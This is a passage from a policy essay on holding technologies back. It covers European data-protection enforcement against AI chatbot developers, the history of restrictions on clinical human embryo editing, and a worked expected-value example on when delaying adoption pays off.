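|---|---|---|
| Explain its use of data in a notice that people see before signing up | 30 April | OpenAI published new information on training data |
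| Base training on consent or legitimate interests instead of a contract | 30 April | The Garante accepted the return of the service but kept the right to examine the legal basis |
| Let people correct false data about themselves, or erase it if correction is impossible | 30 April | OpenAI offered erasure and warned that it might be unable to correct data |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | 30 April | OpenAI published an objection form |
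| Ask users their age | On return | OpenAI added an age question |
| Verify users' ages | Plan by 31 May, system by 30 September | Still outstanding when the service returned |
| Run a public information campaign | 15 May | The Garante later found that OpenAI had not run it |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after an absence of about four weeks. Chan (2023), in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*, reported the new form, the information page and a button for users to confirm their age. The authority welcomed the changes but still wanted age verification and the campaign, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

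The law firm Lewis Silkin tried the objection form and found that the link worked, but could not tell what happened inside the system after someone opted out. It also noted OpenAI's warning about corrections, which OpenAI attributed to the technical complexity of its models. GDPR gives people a right to accurate data about themselves, but the Garante had to accept a weaker remedy for a language model.

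The pause affected only the processing of data from people in Italy. OpenAI did not have to retrain its model, which stayed in use elsewhere. None of the conditions concerned dangerous abilities, such as helping with hacking, because GDPR gives data protection authorities no general power to test for them.

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. According to the Garante (2024), the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had failed to report the breach to the authority, had not informed users properly and had no age verification. It had also failed to run the information campaign required in 2023. OpenAI had met enough of the conditions to return to the market but, according to the authority, then neglected one that was due later. Drug companies have a similar record with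 the studies they are required to do after approval.

OpenAI challenged the fine. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, suspended payment in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision, ruling only on which country's authority could act and not examining whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The Garante had sent the continuing violations to Ireland but argued that it could still punish those that had ended by then. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another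 authority has already taken a final decision. The court added that authorities in other countries had handed over their files on OpenAI.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique by scholars of AI regulation, argues that the court never showed how Ireland could gain power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there. If Ireland lacks that power, no authority can punish what OpenAI did at launch. The objection is serious because, if it is rejected, a company could launch first and escape punishment by opening an Irish office once an investigation had begun. But the law on this point is unsettled, and the scholars suggest the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide it.

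The judgment weakens the power to pause less, because the court listed urgent provisional measures among the exceptions that let a national authority act outside the one-stop shop. The 2023 emergency order led to changes in the product within a month, while the fine took another year and a half and then failed in court.

### Meta, X and DeepSeek

In 2024 Meta planned to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU and neighbouring countries. In June it agreed to pause the plan after intensive talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the pause lasted nearly a year. Meta used the time to write clearer notices, improve the way people could object, remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's outputs. It resumed training in May 2025.

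During the pause, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, which the board adopted in December 2024. Under this opinion, a developer can rely on legitimate interests to train a model if it passes the usual test. An authority can also order the deletion of a model the developer trained unlawfully if a milder measure would not be enough. The pause therefore produced guidance that other developers could also use.

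Meta's revised plan still relied on people objecting. The data of anyone who missed the notice stayed in the training set, which could also include people with no account if they appeared in someone else's post. The agreement also did not stop Meta from training equally capable models on data from elsewhere.

X gave the DPC a more lasting concession. In August 2024 the DPC made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI. No lead authority had used such a power against AI training before. X agreed to suspend this processing permanently, and the case ended in September. The undertaking set no conditions for resuming, but it covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. Because the parties settled, the court did not rule on whether the training was lawful, so other companies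 learned little about the legal limits.

The Garante's action against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went differently because the company did not cooperate. In January 2025 the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The company maintained that EU law did not apply to it. The ban was still in force in March 2026, and DeepSeek had made no changes that would have allowed the Garante to lift it. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market.

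The order could not affect downloaded copies of DeepSeek's open weights, which run without sending data to the company. A business that runs such a copy has its own duties under GDPR, but the authority would have to find the business and open a separate case. About a dozen European authorities were investigating DeepSeek in parallel, according to *Establish, Then Escape?*. Under the Rome court's reasoning, the company could end all those cases by opening an office in one EU country.

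### Slow and uneven enforcement

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, and the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them. The task force published only preliminary views in May 2024. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no authority except the Garante had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT by March 2026. The move to Ireland may have absorbed or frozen several of these cases.

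Courts have also overturned large fines in other fields. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising, almost five years after the data protection authority had imposed it. The judges largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the authority had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault or whether the amount was proportionate. The court invited the authority to reconsider the case.

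The Forum's article credits the authorities with achieving real changes to AI products through negotiation and temporary orders, but criticizes them for issuing hardly any binding decisions on AI training despite publishing a great deal of guidance. Both points seem fair. An agreement with one company can protect people quickly, but it binds nobody else, and a competitor can still claim that its own practices are legal.

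Enforcement also depends on where a company is based and which authority chooses to act. Italy blocked ChatGPT, while other EU countries with the same regulation did not.

### What GDPR has cost

Economists have studied GDPR's effects on apps, investment and competition. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to GDPR. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law reduced app use and consumer benefit by about a third in the long run.

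These effects are very large and hard to separate from other changes at the time. Developers everywhere sell through the same store, so there was no unaffected market for comparison. The long-run figure also depends on the model's assumptions about how many of the missing apps would have become popular.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018. The number of deals in the EU fell by roughly a quarter relative to the United States. Some investors may only have been waiting to see how authorities would apply the new law, and the period studied is too short to show whether deals were delayed or permanently lost.

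*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined how more than 27,000 popular websites used outside technology suppliers for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU, so fewer companies received data about those visitors. But websites tended to drop the smaller suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the advantage of Google and Facebook. Both overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, although GDPR's effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

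None of the three studies estimated the value of the privacy people gained, so they can't show whether the law was worth its cost. They also predate the boom in generative AI. Their most useful finding for staged control is that imposing the same duties on every company can favour large ones, which can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over more customers.

### Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal

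The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale want to make GDPR's duty to justify processing a condition of deployment. In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argue that regulators have relied too much on acting after harm has occurred, when the people harmed have few ways to obtain redress. They propose making high-risk AI unlawful by default. Developers would need a licence before deployment, and to get one they would have to show that their system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and correctable.

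Malgieri and Pasquale take many of these standards from GDPR, which already requires fairness, accuracy and a legitimate purpose. They regard the EU's AI Act as a first attempt at such a regime, but would extend its scope and make the justifications more public. They would also add to GDPR a checkpoint that a developer cannot pass on its own judgment.

The ChatGPT case supports this diagnosis. The GDPR required OpenAI to have a legal basis before it trained on personal data, but the Garante did not examine whether it had one until four months after ChatGPT's launch. A licensing body would have asked for the justification earlier and would not have needed to win a case about a fine.

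Their remedy is easier to apply to a system with one purpose than to a general one. A regulator can test whether a program that ranks job applicants is accurate and whether it discriminates, because the regulator knows what the program is for and can compare the rankings with the applicants' qualifications. A chatbot's developer could hardly prove that it is appropriate for everything people might ask, so the regulator would have to accept proof for a sample of uses or refuse nearly every licence. Licensing would also need far more expert staff than the authorities have used for their occasional investigations, and the cost of applying could again favour the largest companies.

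### The proposed changes to GDPR

EU governments are moving towards looser data protection rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

The position includes a new Article 88bis on AI. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that it would expressly allow companies to process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interests, when they develop or operate an AI system. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its use for training has been legally disputed.

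The member states changed their minds about the clause within six months. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes a compromise text of 15 April in which they explicitly opposed it.

Critics see the change as much more than a clarification. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by lawyer Max Schrems's privacy campaign group, calls it "digital expropriation". noyb argues that the law would simply assume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, even for posts they wrote decades ago. The member states added references to the right to object and to the general duty to comply with GDPR, but noyb points out that both would apply anyway.

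The article's effect depends largely on whether companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use. If so, it would mainly remove a legal doubt. If the law instead presumes that the company's interests prevail, the burden of proof would shift from the company to the person who objects, and GDPR would be a much weaker control on AI training. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, confirms that the right to object would remain and calls the legal basis shaky.

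The member states also rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. The change would have taken some data outside GDPR, and the EU's data protection bodies had opposed it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states did accept new rules that would let developers use sensitive data to train AI under certain safeguards.

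Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position, according to Rudl, although noyb counts Germany among those supporting it. Germany's known complaints include the new rules on website cookies and the lack of a prior study of the package's effects.

The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on GDPR and the related privacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the political camps were still far apart in early October. Once it has a position, Parliament must negotiate a common text with the member states. Until they adopt one, developers and authorities have to work with the current GDPR.

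## How has the editing of human embryos been kept out of clinics?

No country allows a clinic to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The only known births of gene-edited children followed an experiment by the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced them in 2018. Several countries do let researchers edit embryos in the laboratory and then discard them, so the main checkpoint is the transfer of an edited embryo to the womb. Laws, professional norms, unreliable tools and a shortage of suitable patients have all helped to keep clinics from taking that step. Scientific bodies have repeatedly proposed conditions for allowing it, but no international institution is responsible for deciding whether researchers have met them.

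### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford was using it with a virus known to cause tumours. Other scientists feared that the new genes could turn harmless microbes into ones that cause cancer, make toxins or resist antibiotics. In 1974 researchers voluntarily stopped some of these experiments. Schweikart (2019), in *What Is Prudent Governance of Human Genome Editing?*, calls this a de facto worldwide moratorium.

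The halt ended in 1975 at a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where participants agreed to resume the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, based its guidelines on these rules. The NIH later loosened the guidelines as the feared dangers did not appear, but it still requires every institution that does such work to have a biosafety committee.

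Some writers regard the episode as a failure because the dangers turned out to be so small. Schweikart disagrees, because nobody knew how large the risk was at the time and the scientists left room to change their rules as they learned more. The caution also disrupted research fairly little, since the voluntary halt lasted less than a year.

Critics also note that most of the participants were scientists, who concentrated on laboratory safety rather than the social and ethical effects. Berg and a fellow organiser, Maxine Singer, later replied that time was short and that public health was more urgent.

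The small size of the field probably made the halt easier to keep. *Human Possibilities* (ctrlalthuman, 2026), a blog post on embryo editing, points out that the people who could have broken the agreement had written it themselves, and that nobody stood to make a fortune by moving first. The halt was also easy to end, because researchers could investigate most of the feared dangers in a sealed laboratory. By contrast, nobody can find out how an edited embryo grows up without letting it become a child.

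### Patients and embryos

The current debate is about CRISPR, a method from 2012 that made gene editing cheap and fairly precise. A guide molecule leads an enzyme, usually Cas9, to a chosen stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts it. The cell then repairs the cut, and researchers try to steer the repair to make the change they want in the gene.

Doctors can use CRISPR on a patient's somatic (body) cells. The FDA regulates these treatments as drugs, so they go through the usual trials. In December 2023 it approved the first one, Casgevy, for sickle cell disease in patients aged 12 and over (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*).

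Somatic treatments can do serious harm. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a 27-year-old man who died in 2022 from an immune reaction to the virus that carried a CRISPR therapy into his body. But such harm is very unlikely to reach the patient's descendants. The benefit doesn't reach them either, and KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* notes that treated patients can still pass the original mutation on to their children.

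Germline editing, if it worked as intended, would change every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations could inherit a mistake as well as a cure. A regulator could stop clinics from using a faulty method again, but it could not reverse a change that children already carried.

Editing embryos might also be much cheaper than treating patients. Gene therapies routinely cost millions of dollars per person. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded an embryo-editing company, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

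Many governments have separate policies for editing embryos in laboratory research and for using edited embryos in pregnancy. In a 2020 survey of 96 countries cited by Zou and colleagues, 11 allowed researchers to edit embryos in the laboratory, 19 forbade it and 56 had no clear policy. Seventy had clear policies against using edited embryos to produce children, and none permitted it.

### The two conditions of 2015

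In January 2015, 18 people, most of them biologists, met in Napa, California, to discuss what CRISPR might make possible. In March and April, two groups of scientists called for a voluntary ban on its clinical use in the human germline, according to *Trust in Science*. One group included Berg and David Baltimore, who had both organised the Asilomar conference. At about the same time, a Chinese team led by Huang Junjiu published the first experiment to edit human embryos. Fertility clinics had discarded the embryos, which could not have developed into babies, but many Western scientists still condemned the work.

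In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. Its organising committee supported laboratory research on embryos, with oversight, and thought existing rules could cover treatments that edit non-reproductive cells. It opposed using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy problems and there was broad consensus in favour of the proposed use.

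The safety condition resembles what a drug regulator demands, and researchers could gather at least some of the evidence for it. But the committee gave no way to measure a consensus or decide whose agreement counted. Opinion surveys don't settle the matter, because a government could use conflicting answers to defend almost any decision. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, reported by Undark, majorities in every country favoured gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. Majorities in 16 of those countries also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

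In 2017 a committee of the US academies accepted that doctors might one day edit embryos to prevent certain serious diseases, under strict oversight. But *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a survey of ethics statements on heritable editing, found that most opposed it for the time being.

Later statements have kept the two conditions of safety and public agreement. The organisers of the third summit, held in London in 2023, concluded that researchers had not established safety and efficacy and that the public debate was unfinished. China's ethical guidelines of July 2024 also require that the safety problems be solved and that there be a broad social consensus before anyone may consider a clinical trial.

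### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos in which he had used CRISPR to alter a gene called CCR5. He intended the change to make the children resistant to HIV, which their father carried. A court later revealed that a third edited child had been born, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

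The existing controls in China had failed at several points. Ethical guidelines from 2003 prohibited experiments like He Jiankui's but set no criminal penalty for them. The institutional ethics committee did not follow the regulations. Other scientists had known what He was doing, and the geneticist Lluis Montoliu later said that none of them had signed the 2019 call for a moratorium.

In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. China had no specific offence of embryo editing, so the court convicted him under a general law against practising medicine without a licence. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo in a human or an animal.

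The organisers of the Hong Kong summit still considered the risks too great for clinical trials, but they thought it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards such trials. Other scientists, alarmed by the births, wanted governments to commit to a halt first.

### A moratorium or a pathway?

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists called in the journal *Nature* for an international moratorium. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who had helped develop CRISPR. Under the terms described in *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (Reints, 2019), governments would publicly declare that they would not allow any clinical use of germline editing for about five years. Somatic treatments could continue, and so could laboratory research as long as nobody transferred an embryo to a womb.

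After the fixed period, each country could decide for itself. A government that wanted to allow a particular use would first give public notice, consult other countries, justify the use and show that its society broadly supported it. The signatories suggested two years for this debate, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later*. They rejected a binding international ban as too rigid. The NIH backed the call, MIT Technology Review reported.

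Jennifer Doudna, another inventor of CRISPR, declined to sign, saying it was "a bit late to be calling for a moratorium". She thought there might be better ways to stop people from implanting edited embryos. The campaign group Stop Designer Babies wanted a permanent global ban and suspected that a temporary halt would prepare the public for eventual approval. Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of science policy, supported a moratorium but wanted substantial penalties for breaking it.

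Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, argued that the value of a halt depended on whether people used the time for sustained public debate and for building better institutions to guide the technology. The 2019 proposal assigned nobody to do this work internationally. Two months later, Germany's national ethics council went further, recommending a binding international moratorium with regular reviews and a new international agency to assess the scientific, ethical and social questions.

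The call never became an international agreement, although people sometimes write as if it had. *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, an article by a medical ethicist, refers to a five-year international moratorium and objects to strict criteria that other scholars had proposed for trials after it. The ethicist thinks these criteria would stifle a young science that could do much good. The five years passed without any country approving a clinical use.

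The leaders of the US academies and Britain's Royal Society responded to the call for a temporary ban by pointing to an international commission, according to BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*. The commission, which had members from ten countries, published a report in 2020 on how a country might move from laboratory work to a first clinical use. It wanted to begin with serious diseases caused by a single gene, and with couples who had little or no other chance of having a healthy child genetically related to both of them. Under its proposal, doctors could introduce only versions of a gene that are already common in people.

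The commission also wanted researchers to show that they could make the intended change reliably, but found it "difficult to envision" a method that could confirm, before a pregnancy, that every cell of an embryo carried the right edit. The pathway therefore began with a test that scientists could not yet perform. Such a test is a much stricter exit condition than a period of years, which ends whether or not anyone has solved the problem.

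The World Health Organization (WHO) had set up its own committee of 18 members, whose 2021 framework proposed ethical principles and ways for countries to govern all kinds of human gene editing. Both reports were advice, so governments were free to ignore them.

Professional rules were becoming slightly more open at the same time. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which publishes widely used guidelines, moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". Researchers still could not do it, but the new wording implied that this might change.

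### The American budget rider

For about a decade, the US Congress has attached a rider of roughly 100 words to its annual spending bills. The rider prevents the FDA from considering any proposal for a clinical study with gene-edited embryos. Because a company needs the FDA's agreement before such a study, the rider makes it effectively illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, although no US law bans embryo editing outright.

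The rider keeps the FDA's usual 30-day review from starting. A company with excellent safety data would get the same result as one with none, because the agency cannot examine either application. In that respect, the rider works like a ban that sets no conditions for lifting it.

Every year, Congress has to renew the spending-bill rider that stops the FDA from considering applications involving edited human embryos. If lawmakers left it out of one bill, the FDA could begin to consider applications under its normal rules. The rider gives opponents of embryo editing a simple and strict control, but one that could disappear with little public debate. Hurlbut, quoted in Undark, thinks it has "held a line" and bought time for discussion, but also sees less appetite among scientists for that discussion.

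A separate restriction, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, bars federal funding for research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos. American laboratories can still edit embryos with money from companies, foundations or, in most states, state governments.

### Permission for one patient at a time

Britain licenses embryo work through one specialised regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. A laboratory needs a research licence and may not keep an embryo for more than 14 days. Researchers led by the University of Cambridge edited embryos under such a licence to study a gene called NANOG. They grew the embryos for at most six and a half days and published the results in June 2026. British law prohibits using the same technique to have a child.

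The country does allow one heritable procedure, mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and contain a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in that DNA can cause severe disease. To prevent this, doctors move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. They don't edit genes, but a girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children.

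Parliament had to change the law before any clinic could offer the procedure. A clinic also needs a licence from the HFEA, approval for each patient, and a plan for following up the children. Families have had babies through this scheme.

In Britain, the HFEA decides separately whether each patient can have mitochondrial donation, and it could refuse the next patient if an earlier child fell ill. By contrast, once the FDA has approved a drug, doctors can prescribe it to thousands of people without asking the agency again. The drawback of the HFEA's approach is that learning is slow, because a clinic that treats a handful of families may not discover a rare harm for many years, and parents can decline to bring a healthy child back for tests.

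Australia has also legalised mitochondrial donation, but it licenses research, clinical trials and ordinary clinical practice as separate stages. A clinic licensed for research must therefore apply again before it treats patients in a trial.

American clinics cannot offer mitochondrial donation because a congressional budget rider blocks it along with embryo editing. Congress grouped the two together because both make heritable changes. Britain and Australia judged them separately, which let them permit mitochondrial donation, a procedure with a clear medical purpose, without deciding whether doctors should ever edit the germline.

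### A call for ten more years

On 27 May 2025, three organisations that represent the makers and researchers of cell and gene therapies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). Bruce Levine, a past president of one of the three, said that scientists did not have the tools to make the technology safe and would not have them for at least the next decade. David Barrett, the head of another, saw no compelling medical need for it.

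The organisations proposed firmer measures than those in the 2019 call. They wanted countries to strengthen their legal prohibitions. They also proposed denying academic and financial rewards to anyone who did unauthorised work and restricting access to the necessary equipment and materials. The statement has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*.

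The organisations warned that premature use could damage trust in all of genetic medicine, including the somatic treatments that many of their members develop. They therefore have a commercial interest in the halt, but their warning also means that people who know the tools well and earn money from them doubt that the tools are ready for embryos.

The three organisations repeated their position in November 2025, after news reports about companies entering the field (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025)). Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026) argued for a halt until there are strong legal and ethical frameworks and society reaches a consensus. A halt on those terms might last much longer than ten years.

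### The new companies

Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who edited embryos at Oregon Health & Science University, told Undark that for years there had been no sign of anyone pushing the technique towards the clinic. Several companies then appeared in 2025.

Preventive, co-founded by Harrington, has raised $30 million. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2025). The company says it wants to prevent hereditary disease. Katherine Long, a reporter interviewed by KQED, said its executives had privately spoken of a couple interested in taking part. Harrington called this inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term until its preclinical research showed the technology was safe.

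The entrepreneur Cathy Tie co-founded Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. She then started Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under an independent ethics board. By September, the company was testing its technology in cells (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

Tie has also mentioned state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal restrictions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. These laws are meant to give seriously ill patients access to unapproved drugs. The argument looks weak because the laws usually cover only treatments that have already passed a first trial in people, and embryo editing has not been through one.

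A third company, Bootstrap Bio, has made intelligence part of its pitch. Intelligence depends on a person's surroundings and on many genes that each have a slight effect, so experts doubt that editing could raise it much. Customers who want more intelligent children might be disappointed, but they could far outnumber couples with a rare disease.

Some founders have considered going abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive might run experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a meeting in California in June 2025 that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos in a foreign country within 12 to 24 months. The three organisations behind the ten-year moratorium estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade of research.

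NPR (2025) reported that some observers expected the American rules to loosen too, because the Trump administration favours deregulation and supports fertility treatment. Manhattan Genomics had openly campaigned to revise the rider.

### The 2026 base-editing experiment

On 1 June 2026, a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University released *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The team edited embryos with a base editor, a newer tool that changes one letter of DNA and cuts only one of its two strands. In earlier studies, ordinary CRISPR had caused chromosome errors in up to half of the cells of human embryos. The team targeted a gene that affects cholesterol and two genes for the fetal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

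The team compared ordinary CRISPR with base editing at the same places in the DNA. With ordinary CRISPR, 17 of 48 attempts to copy the targeted stretch for analysis failed, which can mean that a large piece of the chromosome, or all of it, was missing. All the base-edited samples gave a copy of normal size. The two targeted chromosomes were also intact in all 117 base-edited cells that the team examined.

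The results also revealed two serious faults. The first is mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells carry different edits. It affected seven of the nine early embryos in which the researchers checked several cells separately. Before a pregnancy, a clinic can test only a few cells, taken from the part of the embryo that forms the placenta. In a mosaic embryo, those cells may have the right edit while some of the cells that will form the child do not.

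The other fault is off-target editing. The guide molecule for the haemoglobin genes also led the editor to 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites. At the worst of them, about 37% of the DNA sequences had changed. The guide for the cholesterol gene led it to only one wrong site, where less than 1% of the sequences had changed. Choosing the guide carefully might therefore solve much of this problem, but researchers would have to prove it for each disease they wanted to treat.

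Jerabek and colleagues call clinical use premature and say that neither of their edits would qualify as a first use under the academies' 2020 report. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that it was not a breakthrough and did not show that the method was ready for clinical use. Saha argued that the real measure of safety is the birth and long-term health of a child.

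The researchers did not start any pregnancies, so the experiment complied with the 2019 call for a moratorium, but it may have broken an informal norm. Alexis Komor, deputy director of a stem cell centre at the University of California, San Diego, described a "gentleman's agreement" that had limited embryo editing in American university laboratories, and feared that the study would lead to much more embryo editing. Egli replied that the first goal was knowledge, and that the toxic effects the team found could not be justified without a medical need. Genomic Prediction, a company that tests embryos for fertility patients, helped fund the study.

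Experts disagree widely about when embryo editing will be ready for use in a pregnancy. The journalist Ashley Smart told OPB (2026) that a few people expect it to be ready within a year or two. Experts more often mentioned three to five years or longer, and some professional groups think it will take decades to show that it is safe.

### Law, norms, safety or weak demand?

Denis Rebrikov's case is some of the clearest evidence that law can stop a willing scientist. After He Jiankui's experiment, Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, proposed to edit embryos so that deaf parents could have hearing children. The Russian authorities did not give permission, and he did not go ahead. The American rider seems to have worked too, since companies with money and a stated interest in embryo editing are lobbying to change it or looking at other countries. Their search also shows the limits of national law,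 because a strict rule in one country can move the first birth to another.

Professional norms failed in 2018, when scientists who knew about He Jiankui's experiment did not stop it. His punishment may have strengthened those norms. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society describes scientists who privately support embryo editing but will not say so in public, and its author thinks they have his punishment in mind. Their silence suggests that a norm can survive after some of its followers stop believing in it. It could then weaken quickly once a few respected researchers speak up.

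Scientists and their institutions can also enforce a norm through contracts. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related tool, prime editing, forbids human germline use in its written licences. A company that wants to edit embryos in a clinic would need a different licence or tool. Universities and government agencies don't need a written licence for their internal research, so the condition mainly restrains businesses.

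The risks of editing embryos did not deter He Jiankui, but they have probably deterred most others. Jerabek and colleagues consider ordinary CRISPR so damaging to embryos that clinical use is highly implausible. A fertility clinic that caused a disabling mutation could expect to be sued and to lose its reputation. This deterrent weakens as the tools improve, and base editing has already removed part of it.

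Medical demand for embryo editing is very small, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can instead create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, test them and implant one without the disease. This fails only if every embryo will inherit the disease, for example when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States fit that description, and described even this figure as probably too high.

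The numbers are higher in some other countries. The 2020 commission estimated that up to 200 couples in India would be certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and there might be thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa whose embryos would all carry the mutations for sickle cell disease. Editing could also help couples who produce few embryos and may have no healthy one to implant. But doctors would normally have to edit before they could tell which embryos needed it, so they would also expose healthy embryos to the risk.

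Weak demand and poor safety probably did much to keep embryo editing out of clinics before 2025. Few people were trying to bring it into clinical use, so governments and professional bodies could maintain the halt with little loss to patients or investors. The years since 2018 are therefore weak evidence that the laws would withstand strong commercial pressure.

That pressure may come from enhancement. Berry told the California meeting that using embryo editing to cure disease offered no real benefit, because embryo testing could already do that, and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley who opposes enhancement, also expects a market for it to develop. If they are right, companies will want to sell embryo editing to many parents whose children would have been healthy without it, and the halt will depend much more on the law.

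## When is it worth holding a technology back until more is known?

Holding a technology back is worthwhile when a mistake would be hard to undo and people will learn something during the delay that could change the decision. The halt on embryo editing has done patients little harm so far. But patients can die when a good drug is delayed, so economists have tried to work out when waiting is justified.

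### A worked example

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a technology that people could use for two periods. There is a 90% chance that it is safe and brings a benefit of 10 in each period. Otherwise it brings no benefit and causes a single, irreversible loss of 200. The table gives the average result of each choice, treating benefits now and later as equally valuable.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
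|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | None | 0 |
| Adopt now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 | −2 |
| Wait one period for a perfect test | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait for a test that catches half the dangers, with no false alarms | 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 | −1 |
| Wait one period without testing, then adopt | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 | −11 |
| Adopt now, if the harm can be stopped after a loss of 20 | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 | 16 |

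Without a test, the government should refuse the technology, because refusing yields 0 and adopting yields an expected −2. With a perfect test, it can wait, adopt the technology if it proves safe, and expect to gain 9. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open "option value". Adopting at once is better than waiting for the perfect test only if the technology has more than about a 95% chance of being safe.

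With the weaker test, waiting and then adopting is worse than never adopting. A technology that passes still has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, and with one period of benefit left, the government can accept a chance of at most 4.8%. It should refuse the technology whatever the result, so the test is useless. The test would have to catch more than 55% of dangers to be worth waiting for. False alarms also reduce a test's value. If the perfect test still caught every danger but wrongly flagged a third of safe technologies, waiting for it would be worth 6 instead of 9.

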